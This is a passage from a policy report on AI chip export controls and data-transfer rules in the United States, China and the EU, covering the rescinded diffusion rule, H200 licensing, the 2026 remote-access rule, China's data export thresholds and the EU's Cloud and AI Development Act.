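Because the limits were shares, a US company that had reached the 50% limit could have installed 100,000 more chips overseas only by installing 100,000 more in the United States. In effect, the US government was planning a compute localization requirement for its own companies. A French cloud company with universal status would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but would not have had to keep a minimum share of its chips in France.

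The rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights. Published weights needed no licence. Companies could also serve foreign users over a network without one, so the rule would have affected where companies trained and stored frontier models much more than who could use them.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and promised a replacement.

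In the meantime, companies received three guidance documents on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and ways to stop buyers from diverting chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, interpreted the change as more checking for exporters but more freedom to work with countries that the old rule would have limited.

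The text of the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion about what was still in force. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have used this confusion to buy high-end processors without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The processors included Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. On May 31, 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such sales had required a licence since November 2023.

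### Agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

After withdrawing the diffusion rule, the administration negotiated with individual governments. On the day of the withdrawal, while President Trump was in Riyadh, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

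In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory. The promise resembles the diffusion rule's 50% minimum, except that a foreign government accepted it as part of a deal.

The licences took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the total processing performance of an H200, so either authorisation alone would have exceeded the diffusion rule's standard allocation for a whole country. G42 and Humain might have qualified for the larger allocations that the rule offered to approved data-centre companies, so the increase over what the rule would have allowed may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

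The bigger difference is how a country gets its chips. Any government in the middle group could look up its allocation under the diffusion rule and the steps for raising it. Access under the bilateral approach depends on what a government can offer, and few have sovereign wealth funds like those of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A negotiated deal lets Washington ask for security measures suited to a particular site, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether those terms or the investment decided the outcome.

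### Licences for the H20 and H200 in China

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and orders that it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China under these licences.

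The legal basis for this was weak. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for processing licence applications. By late August the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement. The amounts were also small. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

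In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times that of the H20. The January 2026 rule on H200 licences offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and requires testing there. Shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff under Section 232, so the charge is not formally a tax on exports.

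The 25% charge does not reduce any security risk from H200s in China. If the chips are not dangerous there, there was little reason to refuse the licences. The arrangement also makes it harder for Washington to persuade its allies that the controls are purely a security measure.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had in its latest quarter sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping them. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. A US licence permits sales, but Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

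### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The controls applied to shipping chips, so they did not cover a data centre in Indonesia that let a customer in Beijing use its chips over a network. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes how Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, was looking for such access in Europe from neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Moonshot mostly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

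The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap. The rule still regulates the chips rather than the rental service. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Officials review these applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator now has to get a licence.

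"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, which would need about 17 years to complete a frontier training run, using the earlier assumptions of 10^26 calculations and chips that achieve a quarter of their peak speed. The same chips could answer roughly 160 million chatbot requests a day. A Chinese developer that rents less than the limit can therefore serve many users abroad but cannot train a frontier model there. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would help with inference much more than with training.

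The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. An operator therefore has to know both who its Chinese customers are and what they run on the chips. On-chip location checks would not help much, since they could confirm that a chip is in Jakarta but not who is using it.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of these restrictions is the bureau's main leverage over foreign operators, which will need new chips within a few years. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

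The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A US hyperscaler can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one, so the rule favours American ownership of compute in these countries. The requirement covers Indonesia and Malaysia even though both had signed reciprocal trade agreements with the United States.

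Commerce is also watching for countries that tolerate evasion. It may consider import restrictions, among other consequences, so a government that fails to police its data centres could put its country's unrelated exports at risk.

The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

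Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.ai had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

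### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they slow Chinese developers and keep most compute in the United States and friendly countries. The strongest evidence for the first claim is how hard Chinese developers have tried to get American chips. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, probably for training. In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). Even if only some of these reports are accurate, Moonshot evidently did not regard Chinese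 chips as an adequate replacement.

The reports also suggest that the controls had gaps. If Kratsios is right, chips that the controls should have kept from Moonshot helped it build Kimi K3, which alarmed Silicon Valley when it came out in July. At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers in the documents would contain only about 256, far too few for a frontier training run. The overseas data centres, which were legal to use in many cases, probably mattered more.

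Chinese developers have also found ways to use less compute. One is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, partly to offset the chip curbs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Another is more efficient model design. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times.

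This makes it hard to say how much of any delay is due to chip controls. One of The Business Times' sources blamed Z.ai's late model partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and the remote-access rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from unnamed people, and a company may exaggerate a rule's harm while the rule is open for comment. The estimate still fits the company's behaviour, and suggests that the rule could delay Chinese developers by months rather than years.

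Critics argue that the controls push China, and perhaps other countries, to develop or buy substitutes. China was already promoting its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause, but they have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. The Trump administration responded by allowing sales of older American chips to China, to keep its developers dependent on them. Sales in 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence that this works. Chinese customers bought few H20s, and the much larger H200 trade stopped within a year of Trump allowing it.

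The diffusion rule's critics also feared that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Nobody can test this because the rule never operated, but China had few chips to spare at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to customers in China.

The claim that controls keep compute with allies is also hard to verify. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they had the money to buy it whatever the licensing rules were. The remote-access rule should give clearer evidence, because it takes Chinese customers away from existing data centres. Asian operators have started to approach American clients, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, according to The Business Times.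 If American clients replace the Chinese ones, the chips will stay in South-East Asia; otherwise, operators there will have less reason to build more data centres.

### The bulk data rule

Since April 8, 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the outflow of bulk sensitive data to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela). It also covers companies based there or at least half owned by their governments or companies, and people who live there or work for those governments or companies.

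The rule applies once a transaction, or several within a year, involves data about enough Americans. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 people for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, 1,000 devices for precise location data, 10,000 people for health or financial records, and 100,000 people for certain combinations of personal identifiers. The rule covers any amount of data linked to the US government, such as the locations of sensitive sites. The rule still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted.

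The rule prohibits selling or licensing such data to any buyer it covers, and it prohibits most transactions that would give such a buyer access to human genomic data. It allows other arrangements, such as hiring a Chinese cloud company, employing someone who lives in China or accepting a Chinese investor, if the American company meets federal security requirements that keep the other party from using the data. When an American company sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries or to companies and people the rule covers.

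The American bulk data rule restricts who can obtain data rather than where it is stored, so it is not data localization in the OECD's sense. An American hospital can store its records in Frankfurt or train a model on them in Singapore, provided that nobody covered by the rule gets access. The US government is concerned that the Chinese government can order Chinese companies to hand data over. Canada's government cloud proposal follows similar reasoning about American companies and the CLOUD Act. The American rule names six adversaries and sets minimum quantities of data, while Canada's proposal could also shut out providers from allied countries. But the American rule can be stricter for the data and buyers it covers, because a sale of health records to a Chinese company is illegal even if both sides promise to protect them.

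The US rule on bulk data transfers is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling did not remove the president's power to block transactions under it.

The rule can also apply to a finished AI model. In one Justice Department example, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce this data when users ask for it. If the subsidiary knows or should know this and sells its parent access to the chatbot, it is making a prohibited sale of the data, even though it never sends the parent the original records.

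## China's data export rules and its drive for domestic chips

China began restricting data exports in 2017, almost eight years before the American bulk data rule took effect. Its rules apply to every destination, and a company's obligations depend mainly on how sensitive the data is and how many people it covers. China's limits on foreign AI chips are newer, and most followed the American controls of October 2022.

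### The three laws

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store on the mainland the personal information and "important data" they collect there. The term covers systems in sectors such as telecoms, energy, finance and transport whose failure could severely harm national security or the public. Operators may send this data abroad only if they have a genuine business need and first pass a government security assessment. The rule is now Article 39 of the law, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET of the version in force since January 2026. That version also commits the state to building computing power and training data resources.

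The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers records of any kind. It requires the authorities to grade data by the harm its loss or misuse could cause, and it extended the export rules for important data to organisations outside critical infrastructure. Article 36 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored on the mainland, even harmless data, to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without government approval (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). A provider that received a CLOUD Act warrant for files in Shanghai could therefore have to break either American or Chinese law.

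The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. A company that sends personal information abroad must use one of three routes overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, unless it is exempt. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as "abroad" under these laws, so a Shanghai bank that sends customer files to its Hong Kong office is exporting them.

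### What counts as important data

The CAC's 2022 rules define important data broadly, as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The Data Security Law leaves ministries and regions to draw up their own detailed catalogues. Guidelines for industry that took effect in April 2025 include data on integrated circuits, key software and electronic components.

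Under guidance that Shanghai issued in April 2026, personal information may count as important data if a dataset covers more than 10 million people, or more than 1 million if the information is sensitive. The threshold is 100,000 for bank accounts, medical treatment records and similar data (China Briefing, *Shanghai Data Export Negative List*, 2026).

Under the CAC's 2024 rules, a company that finds no notice or catalogue covering its data does not have to apply for an assessment, but the same article also tells companies to identify and declare important data themselves. *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) points out that the two instructions seem to contradict each other. Cory (2026), a trade consultant and critic of China's data policy, argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the vagueness lets regulators classify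 commercial data as important after the fact, which would also cancel any exemption the company had relied on. The rules do exclude important data from the exemptions for personal information.

### The three routes

The thresholds below come from the CAC's March 2024 rules, as translated in AppInChina's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). The count toward them restarts every January 1. Sensitive information includes medical records, financial accounts, a person's movements and any data about children under 14.

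| What a company exports in a year | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A security assessment |
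| Any important data, or personal information held by a critical infrastructure operator | A security assessment |

For an assessment, the company applies through the provincial office of the CAC, and an approval lasts three years. A standard contract uses terms written by the CAC. The company signs it with the foreign recipient and files it with the regulator. Under certification, available since January 2026, an approved body vouches for the transfers. Three bodies had registered by the end of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration released list of professional certification bodies*.

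A company cannot keep using the lighter routes, contracts and certification, by splitting up its data exports. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports that once a company's exports cover more than 1 million people in total, or more than 10,000 for sensitive information, it must apply for an assessment that also covers the data it sent by those routes.

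### The 2024 relaxation and later changes

Before March 2024, a company needed an assessment once it had exported information on 100,000 people. China Economic Review reported that thousands of requests for assessment were waiting and only about a quarter had won approval, citing two current and former officials and a data security manager at a Chinese e-commerce company.

The 2024 rules raised the threshold for non-sensitive information to 1 million people. They also exempted transfers needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned (such as a hotel booking), manage employees across borders, or protect someone in an emergency. Exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds. Companies also do not need approval to return foreign personal data that they have only processed in China, which makes it easier for Chinese data centres to serve customers abroad.

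By December 2024 the CAC had completed 285 assessments, and 27 projects had failed, mostly because the company lacked proper consent from the people concerned (Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, in *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*). This failure rate of under 10% leaves out pending applications, so it can't be compared with the earlier approval rate of a quarter. Important data faces a stricter test. Of 44 projects that involved it, seven failed outright, and the CAC approved 325 of the 509 data items, or 64% (MLex, *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says*, 2025).

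Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes, and companies there can export all other data without using any of those routes. By June 2025 five regions had lists covering 17 sectors, and the CAC had confirmed that one zone's list also applied in the others. In April 2026 Shanghai extended its list to the whole city.

Enforcement has meanwhile become tougher. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval. In July 2026 Shanghai's regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, against the local arm of the travel company Trip.com Group. It is the highest fine so far for a breach of the data export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). The law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual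 turnover in serious cases. Since August 20, 2026, companies that hold important data have also had to carry out regular risk assessments.

### An example: a retailer in Shanghai

Suppose a foreign clothing chain registered in Shanghai wants to send the purchase histories of its 3 million loyalty scheme members to Frankfurt to train a shopping assistant.

The chain first checks whether regulators have designated it a critical infrastructure operator, which is unlikely for a clothes shop. It then checks whether any of its data counts as "important data". Purchase histories for 3 million people fall below Shanghai's threshold of 10 million, as long as they contain no sensitive information. Payment details would count as sensitive, so the chain should remove them.

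The contract exemption would probably not cover exporting data to train a model. The chain might need to send an address abroad to deliver a coat, but it doesn't need to train a model to sell one. China Briefing draws a similar conclusion from the Trip.com case: because flight and hotel bookings are exempt, the fine suggests that the company exported data it did not need for them.

The chain would next check the Shanghai negative list, which covers retail, reinsurance, shipping and meteorology. If its data is not on the list, the chain can use the simplified procedure. If it is, exporting all 3 million histories would normally require a security assessment, while a sample of 900,000 members would need only a contract or certification, and a sample of 90,000 would need neither. A developer adapting an existing model may well manage with a sample, so the thresholds constrain this kind of training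 less than they seem to.

The chain must still tell its members about the export, assess the privacy impact and obtain their consent where the law requires it, which may be the hardest step.

A foreign hospital group with treatment records on 150,000 patients would be in a much weaker position, because Shanghai could treat the records as important data, and even without that label the group would exceed the limit of 10,000 for sensitive information. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openess and control* (2026) concludes that China's health data rules allow large-scale use at home but make it difficult to pool data globally.

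Either company could instead train its model in China and take the weights home, since rules about records seldom fit model weights. But it would then need AI chips in China.

### Why foreign cloud companies need Chinese partners

China's telecom rules treat cloud computing as a data-centre business that requires a licence, and for years foreign-controlled companies could not get one. Amazon and Microsoft therefore provide the technology, while Chinese partners hold the licences and run the services. Microsoft's partner is 21Vianet. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the equipment behind its Beijing cloud to its partner, Sinnet, for up to 2 billion yuan. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company backed by Guizhou's provincial government.

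These arrangements make it less clear whether a CLOUD Act warrant served on the American company would reach the data. They also give the Chinese state a domestic operator that it can inspect or punish. Since 2024 a pilot scheme has allowed full foreign ownership of data-centre businesses in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, but the large American cloud companies had already built their Chinese services around partners.

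The CAC has also drafted a rule that would require large online platforms to store personal information in state-vetted data centres. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* compares the trend with Microsoft's former arrangement in Germany, where Deutsche Telekom acted as trustee for customers' data.

### Limits on foreign chips

China first restricted American chips in purchases by critical infrastructure operators. The Cybersecurity Law requires a security review when such an operator buys network products that may affect national security. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviewed products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, and told these operators to stop buying them. It never disclosed the facts behind the decision.

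In 2025, Chinese officials also pressed companies to avoid some foreign AI chips. After Washington agreed in July to license exports of Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials summoned the company to answer security concerns and, according to Bloomberg, urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. These instructions went to particular companies, and Beijing published no general ban.

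In November 2025 Reuters reported a broader measure requiring new data centres that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

Subsidies also encourage data centres to use domestic chips. The Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount offsets one of their main disadvantages.

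Beijing then partly relented. In July 2026 it told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy the H200, stating how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

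That condition would greatly slow training on the mainland. A cluster of 100,000 H200s would need about 47 days for a frontier run, the same as the H800 cluster described earlier. With less than half of the chips on the mainland, the run there would take more than three months. The policy is meant to protect Chinese chipmakers' home market, but it places some Chinese companies' best compute abroad.

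*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft Chinese five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% domestic technology.

### How far domestic chips can replace Nvidia's

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. A 910C peaks at about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so if Huawei met that target, the chips' combined peak speed would equal that of about 470,000 H200s, more than twice the number Beijing was considering letting in. Peak speed overstates how well the 910C performs against the H200, because the Huawei chip has slower memory and less mature software.

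These weaknesses matter less for inference. A slow link or a faulty chip can hold up a whole training run, but a company can spread inference requests over many small groups of chips, so the others keep running when one group fails. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, hit persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend chips for inference.

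Training on domestic chips is possible at a smaller scale. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Huawei hardware. The model has about 16 billion parameters, compared with 750 billion in the company's GLM-5.4.

Developers rarely disclose how much of their training runs on domestic chips, so the evidence from later in 2026 is indirect. According to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August. But analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing was allowing H200 purchases to ease a training bottleneck temporarily, and that it still aimed for self-sufficiency. Beijing would have had little need to allow these purchases if domestic chips had been adequate for the largest training runs. Domestic chips probably now handle a large share of Chinese inference and some training, while developers still prefer Nvidia's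 for frontier models.

### Moving computing to the west

China also tries to influence where data centres are built within its borders. In February 2022 the government approved the last of eight national computing hubs under a plan called "East Data, West Computing". Four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where electricity is cheap and cooler air reduces cooling costs. The others are near the main centres of demand, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

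The plan sends work that tolerates delay, such as storage, offline analysis and much AI training, to the west, and keeps services that need quick replies near eastern cities. The government aimed for the hubs to provide at least 60% of the country's new compute by the end of 2025.

Many data centres built in western China did not attract enough customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity and that the government was considering a national network to sell the surplus computing power. Some projects had counted on state contracts that never came. Chips spread over many underused sites are also of limited use for a large training run.

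### Timing against American measures

| Date | Chinese measure | American measures around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law takes effect | First Section 301 tariffs on China come 13 months later |
| September and November 2021 | Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law take effect | Tariffs, the CLOUD Act and restrictions on Huawei already in place |
| February 2022 | Government completes the list of computing hubs | First broad AI chip controls come eight months later |
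| 2023 | CAC restricts purchases from Micron | Follows the chip controls of October 2022 |
| March 2024 | CAC relaxes data export rules | Follows tighter chip controls of October 2023 |
| August to November 2025 | Officials discourage purchases of Nvidia chips and exclude foreign chips from state-funded data centres | Follows Washington's decision to license the H20 |
| July 2026 | Beijing allows limited H200 purchases | Follows the January rule that opened H200 sales |

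China's legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law on November 7, 2016, the day before Donald Trump first won the presidency, so his tariffs cannot explain it. The trade dispute may have influenced the Data Security Law, which allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data trade or investment. But the Cyberspace Administration of China loosened its data export rules in 2024, while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Delays and the cost to business explain that change better than the trade dispute does.

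The chip measures are much easier to link to American policy, though they were seldom immediate retaliation. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 just after Washington agreed to allow them. Washington's policy changes on the chip that year gave Beijing a good reason not to let Chinese companies rely on it.

### What stays in China and what gets out

China's data rules mostly restrict exports of records from critical infrastructure, important data, and personal information that is sensitive or in large quantities. They do not restrict exports of public web text, the main training material for language models. Companies can also freely export business records that contain neither personal information nor important data.

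Chinese developers send training data abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so their employer could train a model on rented Nvidia chips there. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips. Taking them out of China was legal if the export rules did not cover their contents, which a border officer could hardly have checked.

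Trained models leave China even more easily, because several leading Chinese companies publish their weights. Cory expects Beijing to start classifying AI training data and model data as important data, a category that requires an assessment before export. A strict version of that policy would conflict with the open releases that have attracted users abroad to Chinese models.

The firmest limit on compute applies to state-funded data centres. Private companies can use Nvidia chips they already own, apply for a limited number of H200s, or rent chips abroad. The American remote-access rule now restricts renting abroad, which Nvidia had already begun to limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

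Chips also reach China in violation of US rules. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought Nvidia H200 chips while on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase suggests that Beijing does not hold every public institution to its preference for domestic chips.

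## The EU's cloud sovereignty rules and the dispute with Washington

EU law has no general requirement to keep data inside the EU, but, as in China, companies must meet certain conditions before they send personal data abroad. Several European governments now think these conditions don't address the main risk, which is that an American company can control data that never leaves Europe. In June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, therefore proposed rules on who may run cloud services for public bodies. Washington already regarded the EU's digital rules as trade barriers and could object to the proposal on the same grounds.

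### Conditions on sending data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, offers several legal grounds for sending personal data out of the EU. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Japan, Switzerland and the UK have one. For other countries, companies usually sign standard contract terms with the recipient. The exporter must also check whether the destination's laws would let the authorities override the contract and, if so, add protection such as encryption or stop sending the data.

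Under EU law, remote access to personal data from abroad counts as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it. TikTok appealed. It had already promised to spend €12 billion over ten years on a European data programme that includes data centres in Ireland and Norway. No EU law required TikTok to build them, but storing data locally makes the transfer rules easier to meet.

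The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, both after complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In the 2020 case it found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. President Biden then ordered limits on surveillance and set up a review court. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only American companies that certify they follow its principles.

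Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's removal in January 2025 of three members of the board that oversees US surveillance. A president could also revoke Biden's 2022 order limiting surveillance, on which the framework relies. If the framework ended, companies would have to rely on standard contracts, and many would probably keep more European data in Europe.

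Since September 2025, the Data Act has applied to non-personal data, such as a manufacturer's designs and probably a model's weights. Cloud providers must take adequate steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining this data when it is held in the EU, if that would break European law. A provider may obey a foreign court order that rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, the order must be specific and give reasons, and a court in the foreign country must be able to review the provider's objections and take European legal interests into account.

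An American CLOUD Act warrant might well pass the Data Act's tests for handing data to a foreign government, because a judge issues it for particular data and the provider can ask a court to consider foreign law. The Data Act is therefore much weaker than China's Data Security Law, which forbids any such handover without the Chinese government's approval.

### From the location of data to control of the provider

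France went further with SecNumCloud, a security certificate from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Since a revision in March 2022, certified providers must have their head office in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may own no more than 24% of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together no more than 39%. French ministries generally need a certified or equivalent service to put their most sensitive data on a commercial cloud.

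These limits apply to the provider's owners but allow foreign software. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology in France and obtained the certificate in December 2025. A US warrant served on Google should not reach S3NS's customer files, because Google does not hold them. But S3NS still needs Google's updates, and Washington could in principle restrict them.

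France also wanted ownership rules in the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services, which the EU's cybersecurity agency has been drafting since 2019. Drafts from 2022 onwards would have reserved the highest level for providers that were headquartered in Europe and protected from foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland, several other member states and American companies objected, and a March 2024 draft dropped these requirements. The EU has still not adopted the scheme. The Commission now treats it as a purely technical certificate and has moved the question of foreign control into a separate law.

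### The Cloud and AI Development Act and data-centre capacity

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, has one set of measures to get more data centres built in the EU and another to reduce public bodies' dependence on foreign providers. The two sets treat American companies very differently.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) put the EU's data-centre capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. The EU had 20% of the world's capacity and the United States 42%, although their economies are of similar size. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland held 65% of the EU total, and grid capacity shortages had led to limits on new data centres around Dublin and Amsterdam. The Commission wants to triple capacity within five to seven years, which would mean about 37 gigawatts.

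Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the Act's entry into force. The state would carry out the environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and issue a shared permit, so developers would need extra permits only for what it did not cover. Authorities would have 12 months to decide on a complete application. The Commission could also name "strategic projects", which would qualify for public funding. Each project would have to meet at least two of five criteria, such as supporting public services, helping to stabilise the grid or using European chips.

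The shared permit would not include the grid connection, which is the main obstacle in Dublin. Governments would only have to analyse each zone's energy needs and make sure grid operators consider the results. Faster permits may therefore help most in places with spare electricity.

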